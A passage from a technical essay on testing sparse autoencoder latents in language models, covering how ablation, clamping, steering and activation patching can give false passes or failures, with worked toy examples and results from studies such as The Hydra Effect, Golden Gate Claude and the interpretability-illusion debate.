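| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

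These results describe populations of latents, and most of the individual effects are tiny. A logit change of −0.003 lowers the odds of a word by about 0.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, ablation moved the logit by more than 0.1 for about 70% of the 2,872 latents tested. Across all six models, it did so for only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns, compared with 58% for numbers. Showing that a particular latent is needed requires testing that latent, and thousands of such tests will produce some false passes. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) presents a method that builds up evidence for each latent from paired runs with and without it, and limits the expected share of false passes across the whole dictionary.

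The selection rule also contributed to the effect, because removing a direction that resembles a word's own vector may lower that word's score whatever the latent represents. When Cho and colleagues compared single-word latents with the other latents closest to them in alignment, the single-word latents still had significantly larger effects at eight of the nine layers tested. But at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the comparison latents lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, against 1.91 for the single-word latents. Also, if a latent fires on "Manhattan", the logit at that token is the score for "Manhattan" appearing again as the next word, so a drop in it doesn't show that the model needs the latent to answer a question about Manhattan.

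### What the 96–98% recovery means

The study's most striking claim, drawn from the last column of the table, is that under LlamaScope a word returns to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time after ablation. For the other two families the share is 62–71%, except for GemmaScope on Gemma-3-1B, where it is 91%.

"Recovery" is a misleading name for this measure. Cho and colleagues converted the activation at the layer they had just edited directly into word scores, skipping all later layers, and checked whether the word's rank was still within twice its old value or within a small minimum rank. The measure therefore can't detect repair by later layers, and the word's rank may never have dropped in the first place. They interpret a high share as redundancy, meaning that other latents at the same layer still carry the word.

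That could be right, but an edit too weak to matter would give the same result. Ablating the control latents left the word near its old rank at least 99.96% of the time. The two LlamaScope rows also differ considerably. Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest median drop in logit, so its ablations changed the logits even though the words kept their ranks. The median drop on DeepSeek-R1-8B is about as small as on the Gemma models. The study also didn't run LlamaScope dictionaries on a Gemma model, so the difference between dictionary families may partly be a difference between models.

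Comparisons within one model give better evidence that the dictionary matters. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") changed the logit by −0.38 with the GemmaScope dictionary and by −2.72 with the BatchTopK one. At layer 1 of the same model, Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries that allow a fixed number of latents to be active on each token. The mean change was −0.152 with 25 active latents and −0.036 with 100. This fits the idea that allowing more active latents spreads a word over more of them, so that each one matters less. A similar comparison for another design, which does not fix the number of active latents, showed no trend. How much a latent appears to be needed therefore depends partly on how the dictionary divides up the activation.

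### Two latents with the same job

The simplest case of false failure has two latents and the output

$$y = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2)$$

with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. Zero-ablating latent 1 gives $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, so nothing changes, and the same goes for latent 2. Removing both gives 0. A researcher who tests latents one at a time will conclude that the model needs neither, although together they account for the whole output. The gradient is no help here. At $a_1 + a_2 = 2$ the output is flat, so both latents get an attribution of zero.

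Even the joint test depends on the type of ablation. Suppose each of the two latents fires on half of the reference text, always at a value of 1 and independently of the other.

| Edit to both latents | Values after the edit | Average output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean-ablation | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Resampling at every token | each 0 or 1 at random | 0.75 | 0.25 |
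| Resampling nonzero values only | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mean-ablation misses the dependence completely because two half-strength signals still add up to enough.

A single latent in one dictionary may be split into several in another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore fits a weighted sum of the second dictionary's latents to the original latent's contribution, since no single latent in that dictionary can reproduce a split latent. Nobody knows how common splitting is in most dictionaries. In *Many Are My Names*, a study of the personas that chat models adopt, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) assumed, based on measurements of other dictionaries, that one feature spreads over two or three latents.

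The reconstruction error $e$ can also carry whatever part of the concept the dictionary failed to capture, and an edit that keeps $e$ keeps that part too. The Alignment Forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* describes an experiment on grammatical agreement in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the errors destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a small group of latents in later layers recovered it completely. The errors were apparently carrying information that later layers represent in their latents.

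### A specific latent that absorbs a general one

Training can also silence a general latent exactly where a more specific one fires. Let the first coordinate of $h$ represent lying, and the second whatever is particular to perjury, which never occurs without lying. An ordinary lie is $(1,0)$ and a perjury is $(1,1)$. Compare two dictionaries:

- One has the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. On a perjury both latents fire at 1, so the activations sum to 2.
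- The other has the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. On a perjury only its second latent fires, at $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

Both dictionaries reconstruct both cases perfectly. The training objective penalises the sum of the activations, so the loss is lower for the dictionary in which the perjury latent has absorbed the lying direction. In that dictionary, the lying latent fires on every lie except perjury. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proves, for a similar construction, that reconstruction can be perfect even when the general and specific latents never fire on the same token.

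An ablation test of a lying latent needs examples of several kinds of lie. If every example is a lie told under oath, zero-ablating the lying latent changes nothing, because the latent is silent on perjury. The latent then appears to have failed, even though the same ablation removes the whole lying signal on lies told to a friend. Ablating the perjury latent on perjury also removes the whole signal, which would make the perjury latent look like the latent for lying. The experimenter should therefore also check which latents fire on the kinds of lie where the lying latent is silent.

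### Removing information that the task requires

These examples are constructed, but false failure also occurs when a task nearly forces the model to use the information. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one noun phrase. The right answer depends only on how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of inference. "She owns an apple" implies "she owns a fruit", but "she owns no apple" does not imply "she owns no fruit".

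They applied amnesic probing to the vector that goes into the model's final classifier, removing directions until new probes could no longer find the property. The table shows the results for the two models that had extra training on this kind of inference. Both were about 80% accurate before the removal.

| Information removed | Change in accuracy, first model (points) | Change in accuracy, second model (points) |
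|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Effect of the context | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Both | +0.32 | −1.67 |
| The correct answer itself | −1.57 | −16.53 |

Rozanova and colleagues reject the ablation test's implication that the first model uses neither of the two properties that determine the answer and barely uses the answer itself. They suggest that the probes removed too few directions from a highly redundant activation, because each step removes few directions when a property has only two or three values. The usual control did not help, because removing a small number of random directions also had no effect.

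Rozanova and colleagues describe the final classifier as linear. If so, its continued success means that linear information about the answer remained after their probes no longer detected it. The removal was therefore incomplete, and there were no later layers that could have compensated for it.

They then reversed the test, keeping only the directions that the probes had found and deleting everything else. Accuracy rose steeply as they added back the directions for the answer or for the two properties combined, and nearly as steeply for the relation between the phrases. For the effect of the context, accuracy did not rise much faster than with random directions. The reversed test therefore recovered most of what the original had missed.

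The same reversal works in the two-latent case, where the output is still 1 if we keep only latent 1. But keeping a latent tests whether it is enough, not whether the model needs it. The test also requires a strong control, because accuracy will eventually return as we keep more directions. In Rozanova and colleagues' experiments, keeping as few as three random directions sometimes restored the model's original accuracy and sometimes left it far lower.

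### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also fail because the rest of the model responds to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between tokens), another attention layer changed its output and made up for some of the loss. The effect appeared even in models trained without randomly switching parts off, a practice that might have caused it. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers, which are another type, normally lower the score of the model's leading answer.

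*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work from whole layers to individual attention heads, and from a set of factual prompts to ordinary training text. It found self-repair in several models, but the repair was imperfect and noisy, and its amount varied from head to head. Some of it came from a small set of "erasure" neurons in the MLP layers, which normally cancel part of what earlier components write and cancel less when an ablation removes that output.

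This mechanism raises the question of whether anything switches on to repair the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of what looks like repair comes from a counterweight already active in the undamaged model. A single deletion can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Suppose component A contributes 3 to the output. Component B could be a counterweight that always subtracts half of A's contribution, or a backup that contributes 1.5 only if A's contribution falls below 1.

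| Contribution of A | Output with a counterweight | Output with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (untouched) | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.5 (halved) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 1.5 |

Ablating A lowers the output by 1.5 in both columns, which is half of what A contributes directly. Halving A lowers the output by 0.75 with the counterweight and by 1.5 with the backup, so testing partial reductions as well as full ablation distinguishes the two cases.

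A small drop correctly measures A's net effect on the output, 1.5, when there is a counterweight, but it understates A's role when there is a backup, because the model has a second way to produce the same effect. Most of this evidence concerns attention heads, layers and neurons, so it is still unclear how often later layers compensate for the loss of a single latent.

### Ablating groups

If several latents carry a concept, it makes sense to ablate them as a group. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) built such groups from the latents' activations on a few prompts to Gemma-2-2B.

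1. At each layer, keep the latents that are among the five most active on any token of the prompt.
2. Link two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations rise and fall together across the prompt, with a correlation above 0.9.
3. Discard latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text, and treat each set that remains connected as a group.
4. Zero-ablate each group and measure how far the model's predictions shift.

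Only two or three groups per prompt usually had a large effect. Before any ablation, the model answered a prompt about the capital of China with "Beijing" at 97% probability. Ablating the China group made "Madrid" the most likely answer, at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". Ablating the "capital city" group left words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing" at the top, each at 12% or less. The pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the drop because it shows that the model still named a capital without the China group.

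Deng and colleagues then compared groups with the single latent whose ablation had the largest effect. They ablated the concept in the prompt and amplified another, so that the model would answer a question about China with the answer for Nigeria. On country facts, using groups worked 96% of the time when replacing the country, 93% when replacing the type of fact and 90% when replacing both. The rates for single latents were 83%, 83% and 75%.

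The groups did better, but for these concepts one well-chosen latent already produces most of the effect. The comparison also mixes ablation with amplification, so it doesn't measure necessity alone. Deng and colleagues chose the final groups partly by hand, and their edits discard the reconstruction error; discarding it may add to the effect. Groups were less successful at replacing words in translation (75%) and verbs in grammar tasks (48%).

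Like amnesic probing, group ablation needs a random control of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) compares each selected group with random groups of equal size and similar activation frequency and strength. Its tasks require the model to infer a pattern from examples in the prompt. In one task, ablating nine selected latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random groups left it at 93.6% on average. In another, ablating five selected latents left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for random groups. Both differences are statistically significant, but only the nine-latent result suggests that the model depends heavily on the selected group.

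### Whether a group's success credits its members

Suppose that ablating a group of two latents takes the output from 1 to 0. At least three arrangements would produce this result:

| Rule for the output | Both latents at 1 | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1, a_1+a_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each supplies half: $(a_1+a_2)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are required: $\min(a_1,a_2)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

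A group that also included a third latent with no effect would pass the test just as easily. Passing therefore shows that the model needs something in the group, but it takes another experiment to show that a particular latent contributes.

One option is to ablate the latent again after removing its possible substitutes. In the first row of the table, latent 1 has no effect on its own but an effect of 1 once latent 2 is removed, while the useless third latent has no effect in either case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to parts of a model's circuits. It removes components known to support a behaviour, then looks for others whose ablation now has a larger effect than before. Another option, which takes more computation, is to calculate a component's Shapley value, which is its average effect over many combinations of removed components. With the either-is-enough rule, this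 assigns half the effect to each working latent and none to the useless one.

Both options make it easier for a latent to pass. An experimenter who tries enough combinations will find one in which an irrelevant latent seems to matter, especially after ablating so much that the model behaves erratically. It would be safer to choose the combinations on one set of prompts and test them on another.

A latent that passes may still not match the concept on the list. If one latent carries lies to friends, another carries lies to the police, and a third carries perjury, the group could pass a test for lying and each member could pass for its own kind of lie. The dictionary would then have a group of latents for lying but no single latent for it. Deng and colleagues' groups link latents across layers, and their China group spans nearly the whole model, so some members may just repeat the same information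 from one layer to the next. Reporting groups and single latents separately avoids attributing to one latent a concept that a group of thirty carries.

### Steering instead of ablating

Danilov and colleagues decided against ablation in their August 2026 persona study of Gemma-3-4B, which examined what each latent does for the model's default assistant character and for roles such as a janitor or a talking dog. They argue that ablation often gives false negatives in this setting. Other latents may carry the same information, and the model also attends to the information at several tokens, so it can rebuild at one position what the experimenter removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it.

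They therefore steered each latent in both directions, at twice its peak activation. Adding a signal works even when other carriers exist. In the either-is-enough case, when both latents are inactive, raising latent 1 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Strong negative steering can also succeed where ablation fails. With both latents at 1, steering latent 1 by −2 gives an output of $\min(1, -1+1) = 0$, because the edit removes latent 1's contribution and also cancels latent 2's.

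The argument is a good reason not to reject a latent because of one failed ablation, but it doesn't make steering a test of need. In the negative-steering case, the edit subtracts more than the latent ever contributed, so the drop shows that the output responds to the direction, not that the model was relying on this latent. Calling the failed ablations "false negatives" also assumes that the latents were responsible for the behaviour in ordinary use, which is the point in dispute. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering takes the model outside its normal range. Between 40% and 72% of the random directions they tried, depending on the layer, also had effects consistent enough to pass their steering filter.

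If steering with a latent has the expected effect but ablating it does not, the latent may be one of several that carry the concept, or it may lie along a direction that the model responds to but does not normally use. Ablating it together with the other candidate latents, at the tokens where they fire, can help distinguish these cases.

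## Clamping and steering as tests of whether a latent is enough

Suppose a witness makes an honest statement, and the model assigns "yes, the witness lied" a probability of 0.1. An experimenter clamps the lying latent at a high value, and the probability rises to 0.8. Adding that much of the latent's direction was enough to change the answer on this prompt, given everything else in the model's activations. But when a witness really lies, the model may use a different direction to reach the same answer.

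A latent that carries the concept can also fail this test. If the output follows the both-are-required rule, $\min(a_1,a_2)$, then raising latent 1 does nothing while latent 2 is inactive. The result also depends on which tokens the experimenter steers. In their persona study, Danilov and colleagues found three early-layer latents that made Gemma step out of a role it was already playing and comment on the role as the assistant. This happened only when the steering covered at least part of a later user turn, so steering only the model's replies would have missed the effect.

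### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known clamping experiment, from May 2024, used a latent that Templeton and colleagues found in the largest of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. It also responded more weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent at 10 times its highest value on the dictionary's training data made Claude begin to identify itself as the bridge. The edit applied at every token and kept the reconstruction error. Clamping a latent for transit infrastructure at 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

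For a limited time, Anthropic also released a version of the model with the bridge latent turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes replies that begin to focus on the bridge. In his own *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison asked this version to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color".

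The experiment was good evidence because it tested a prediction. Templeton and colleagues interpreted the latent using only text on which it was active, then intervened on text where it was inactive. A latent for something unrelated would probably not have made the model talk about this particular bridge.

The latent's role at ordinary strengths is less clear. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical LessWrong post, accepts that the latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but points out that Anthropic's own automatic rater scored the median text on which it fires as irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations affect behaviour most and that very weak ones may not mean much. Clamping at 10 times the maximum can't settle this, because it tests none of the activations, weak or strong, that real text produces.

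### How strong the edit should be

Experimenters usually express clamping strength as a multiple of the latent's observed maximum, $M_i$, so clamping at $k$ means setting $a_i = kM_i$. This makes latents with different typical activations easier to compare, but $M_i$ depends on the text the experimenter searched. A larger sample is more likely to contain a token with an extreme activation, which raises $M_i$ and makes "twice the maximum" a stronger edit.

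Templeton and colleagues typically tried values of $k$ from −10 to 10. Interesting effects usually required values outside the observed range, and the strength needed varied between latents. At around ±100 the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. So as strength rises, the target behaviour may not change at first, then change as expected, and finally disappear along with fluent text.

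Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly individual latents must be steered to increase refusals. From dictionaries for four open models, they chose latents that were more active on unsafe requests than on neutral text and whose direction could change the model's output. They steered with each latent at strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points across 100 prompts. Unlike $k$, these strengths were not scaled to each latent's own maximum.

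The table shows how many of 100 latents had reached the threshold by each strength, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Strength | Latents that had reached the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 62 |
| 5 | 87 |
| 10 | 88 |
| 20 | 88 |

An experimenter who tried only a strength of 2 would have rejected 65 latents that passed at higher strengths, up to 10. The experimenter also chooses how large an effect counts as a pass. In a larger dictionary for the same layer, 3% of latents never raised refusals by 5 points, 11% never raised them by 10 points and 30% never raised them by 20 points.

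Strong edits also make the outcome harder to measure. Khan and colleagues excluded completions that were very short, repeated one token many times, or were very improbable under the unsteered model. This removed about 24% of the data at layer 20. Their refusal detector searched for phrases such as "I cannot", and its agreement with an independent judge fell from 78% overall to 60% at a strength of 10 and 50% at 20. This happened mainly because repetitive nonsense contains no refusal phrases, so the detector counted it as compliance. A latent could therefore appear to stop causing refusals when the model has stopped producing sentences.

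The same steering strength can also have different effects at different layers. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 24 produced so much degenerate text that Khan and colleagues excluded the results from their main analysis. They attribute this to the larger activations at that layer, which in their setup made the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22. Danilov and colleagues, by contrast, found that preliminary steering had little effect near the end of their model, with only five blocks of computation left.

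Reporting the target effect and a measure of fluency across the whole range of strengths is therefore more informative than reporting a single strength. But trying many strengths gives an irrelevant latent more chances to pass the test. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and testing it on another addresses this problem, as it does for combinations of ablated latents.

### Steering in both directions

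A latent's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so its decoder direction has a definite sign. Adding the direction should introduce the concept, and subtracting it should remove the concept. Templeton and colleagues showed both effects for a latent that fires on errors in computer code. When they clamped it at a large positive value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it at a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. After they added a marker for a new line of code to the prompt, the model also rewrote the code correctly, although this result depended on the details of the prompt.

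Testing both signs helps to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of disturbing the model. Let $\Delta m(s)$ be the change in the output measure after steering by $s$. We can split it into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that does not:

$$\Delta m(s) = \frac{\Delta m(s)-\Delta m(-s)}{2} + \frac{\Delta m(s)+\Delta m(-s)}{2}$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a witness having lied. Steering up with the lying latent raises this to 0.8, but steering down by the same amount also raises it, to 0.7. The changes are +0.3 and +0.2, so the part that reverses with the steering direction is 0.05 (half their difference) and the part that does not is 0.25 (their average). Most of the increase from steering up therefore comes from pushing the activation away from its normal value, in either direction.

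The experimenter needs to predict the sign in advance, because accepting a change in either direction doubles the chances of a false pass. For witnesses, turning up the lying latent should lead to more accusations. The prediction is less clear for the model's own lies, because turning up a latent that represents "this is a lie" might make the model lie more often or admit that it is lying.

Not every concept has a meaningful negative, though, and if the latent is inactive on a prompt, there is nothing to remove. A response to only one sign of steering is therefore weaker evidence than a response to both, but it isn't enough to reject the latent.

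In the geometry study, 46 of 100 latents at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B never raised refusals by 10 points at any positive strength. Khan and colleagues inspected the raw outputs and found that refusals dropped substantially at a strength of −20, so they concluded that these latents were responsive but too hard to steer upward. They may be right, but degenerate text at that strength could also explain part of the drop.

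### Borrowing an effect from neighbouring directions

Templeton and colleagues had to clamp a latent at 10 times its maximum to see an effect, and they suspected this was because they changed only one latent at a time, when latents with related meanings usually fire together. If three latents each normally contribute 1 to a concept, and the behaviour appears once the total reaches 3, then clamping one of them at its usual value of 1 does nothing, but clamping it at 3 makes up for the two that are missing.

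A latent that does not carry the concept can behave in the same way. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the latent's direction $d_i$ and the direction $d_j$ that the model uses for the concept. Steering by $s$ along $d_i$ moves the activation by $sc$ along $d_j$. Suppose a latent for courtrooms has a cosine of 0.3 with the lying latent, and the lying latent's maximum is 3. Steering by 10 with the courtroom latent then moves the activation by 3 along the lying direction, as far as the lying latent would at its maximum. The model may then call the witness a liar, in which case the courtroom latent passes the test.

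The geometry study's main finding fits this account. Khan and colleagues measured how crowded each latent is by its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded areas generally needed less strength to raise refusals. Among latents that reached the threshold, the rank correlation between crowding and the strength required was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.288 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and around −0.2 at the two layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B. At the Gemma-2-9B layer, latents that were easy to steer also had neighbours about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an estimated refusal direction.

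This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. The estimated refusal direction was the average direction of the latents under study, so it was not an independent measure of what the model uses to refuse. On Qwen3-8B, crowding did not predict the strength required among latents that responded, and latents that never responded tended to be in more crowded areas, the opposite of what we would expect from recruitment. The study covers only refusals, and it didn't test whether the effect disappears when the neighbours' contribution is removed.

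That experiment would subtract the part of $d_i$ that points along its neighbours, then steer with what remains. If the target behaviour still appeared, overlap with those neighbours would not explain it. If the behaviour disappeared, the latent might be irrelevant, or it might be one of several latents that share the concept, in which case the subtraction would have removed the concept itself.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

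An edit can also produce the right behaviour by activating a part of the model that is normally idle. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen in experiments that patch one direction of an activation. Let $h_B$ be the activation on the prompt being edited and $h_A$ the activation on another prompt. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

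$$h' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Patching along $v$ changes the output in the intended way only if the activation's component along $v$ differs between the two prompts and later layers respond to that component. A direction that represents the concept has both properties, but so can the sum of two unrelated directions. One is *disconnected*, meaning that its value differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the value of the dormant one, which then affects the output.

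Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x,0,x)$ and then computes $2h_2 + h_3$, which is $x$. The first hidden unit is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always zero. The third carries $x$ to the output. The table shows the effect of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

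| Patched from the run with input 5 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole hidden state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching either of the first two units doesn't change the output, but patching along the diagonal between them changes it exactly as patching the third unit does. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal carries the input.

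Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their task, the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then handed some milk to someone, and it has to name the recipient. Earlier work had shown that the model arrives at the answer, "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. To find a direction for name order, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They applied DAS inside an MLP layer that the earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream, where other components write the name-order signal.

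The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, on average. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed. The figures in brackets are the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name.

| What the patch changed | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
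| Disconnected part alone | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, the learned direction did not rely on its disconnected part, and patching the whole activation had a similar effect. In the MLP layer, removing a part that cannot affect the output eliminated most of the learned direction's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion because the patch made the layer carry information about name order when it normally carries almost none. They found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

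### The reply by the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information across many units. They argue that real activations normally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a faithful representation will often have a disconnected part. In their view, the copying network computes something like $x - x + x$, which passes the input along in two ways, and neither should be called the real one.

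They also show that the test for the illusion can reject a direction that everyone agrees is good. In the copying network, the third unit's direction is $(0,0,1)$. Its component $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ has no effect on the output, because $2\times(-0.4)+0.8=0$. Patching along the remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction loses 80% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

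This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it restores the output to 5, and it does the same for the diagonal direction. Without rescaling, the diagonal gives 2.6 and looks better than the third unit. The test cannot identify the good direction in this network with or without rescaling, because the network has only one output number and every remainder therefore points the same way. GPT-2's MLP layer writes a vector of 768 numbers, so the test could distinguish between directions there.

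Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP patches switched GPT-2's answer on at most 4.2% of prompts, although it does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting switched answers is too strict a test for a single component, because several components usually contribute to an answer. Three components that each removed half of the model's preference would reliably reverse it.

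Part of the dispute is about which question the experiment should answer. Wu and colleagues are right that a successful patch reveals something true about the network if the question is whether the direction can control the model. But the −8% from patching the whole layer is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally pass name order through this layer, and a claim that a dictionary contains one of the model's concepts is closer to a claim about what the model normally does.

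Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the copying network are artificial, because rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the good and the illusory directions. But they argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

Unlike DAS, dictionary training does not reward a decoder direction for its effect on the output. This helps, but searching thousands of latents for the one with the largest effect introduces a weaker form of the same selection. Steering is also more likely than patching to activate dormant pathways. Because the experimenter chooses the value, steering can activate a dormant direction without the disconnected direction that patching needs. In the copying network, patching the second unit does nothing because its value is zero in both runs, but steering it by 2 changes the output from 1 to 5.

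### Keeping the dose within the natural range

The simplest precaution is to clamp a latent at values it reaches on real text. If the lying latent ranges from 2 to 6 when a witness lies, an effect at 4 is better evidence than an effect at 60.

Even so, an activation can be unnatural as a whole when the patched latent has a natural value. After patching the third unit, the copying network's state is $(1,0,5)$. Each number is normal for its unit, but no input produces that combination, since the first and third units are always equal on real inputs. The misleading patch also passes any check on its size. The edited state has the same value along the diagonal as the real run with input 5, and the edit is only half as long as the difference between the two real states.

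A latent that normally works together with others can also fail the test when it is clamped to a normal value. The experimenter could raise all the latents that usually fire together, each to a normal value, but success would then show only that the group is enough.

### Comparing with random directions of equal length

Steering the same distance along random directions shows how often an edit of that size has an effect regardless of direction. If half of the random directions pass a test, passing it at most doubles the odds that a latent matters, even if every latent that matters passes. False passes should be rarer in a test for one named concept than in a test that accepts any consistent change in behaviour, such as the one Danilov and colleagues used.

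Steering with random directions does not control for the effects of a latent's neighbours. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, and less in larger models. In Khan and colleagues' smaller Gemma dictionaries, the average similarity between a selected latent and its closest neighbour was about 0.4. Steering with a random direction therefore activates any one latent much less than steering with the tested latent activates its closest neighbour. A stricter control would steer with other latents that have similarly close neighbours but are unrelated to the concept. Khan and colleagues used neither control because they were comparing latents with one another rather than testing whether each one carried refusal.

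### Taking values from real prompts

The experimenter can avoid choosing a strength by patching the lying latent's value from a prompt where the witness lies into a matching prompt where the witness is honest. For comparison, they can then patch the whole activation at the same layer and token. This second patch shows how large an effect to expect from that location, since it copies everything the model computed there.

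Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how one part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on the two prompts, and split it into perpendicular parts $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. If the output responds roughly in a straight line with slope $w$, then

$$w^\top\Delta = w^\top\Delta_1 + w^\top\Delta_2$$

The effect of $\Delta_1$ can exceed the total effect only if $\Delta_2$ pushes the output in the opposite direction. For the GPT-2 results, this approximation implies that the rest of the MLP layer contributed about −55 points, while the learned direction contributed 46.7. Even in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the learned direction faithful, the rest contributed about −17 points. A moderate excess therefore doesn't prove that there is an illusion, nor does a larger effect prove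 a better match.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the excess comes from how DAS is trained. When a small Qwen model judged movie reviews, for example, a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The training for these directions kept rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the real input, the excess mostly disappeared. By the same reasoning, someone who sweeps steering strengths and reports the largest effect is selecting for excess. It would be better to look for the strength that matches the difference between real prompts.

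The comparison is limited because patching the whole activation at one token can understate what the model does, since later layers still use the other tokens from the original prompt. In the same movie-review example, the two prompts differed in two words, and patching an early layer at either word alone moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

Matching the effect of the whole activation also does not show which route the network normally uses. In the copying network, the third unit and the misleading diagonal each change the output by 4, the same as the whole state. If the lying witness contradicts the evidence and the honest one does not, a latent for contradiction could pass the test for lying, with natural values and a realistic effect.

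## Whether the intervention changes this concept and little else

Suppose that ablating the lying latent lowers the probability of "yes, the witness lied" from 0.9 to 0.5. The model may no longer represent the lie, or the edit may have damaged the model so badly that it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every yes-or-no question. A test that measures only the answer about lying can't distinguish these cases, so the experimenter also needs to measure specificity, which is how much an intervention changes behaviour related to the target concept while leaving other behaviour alone.

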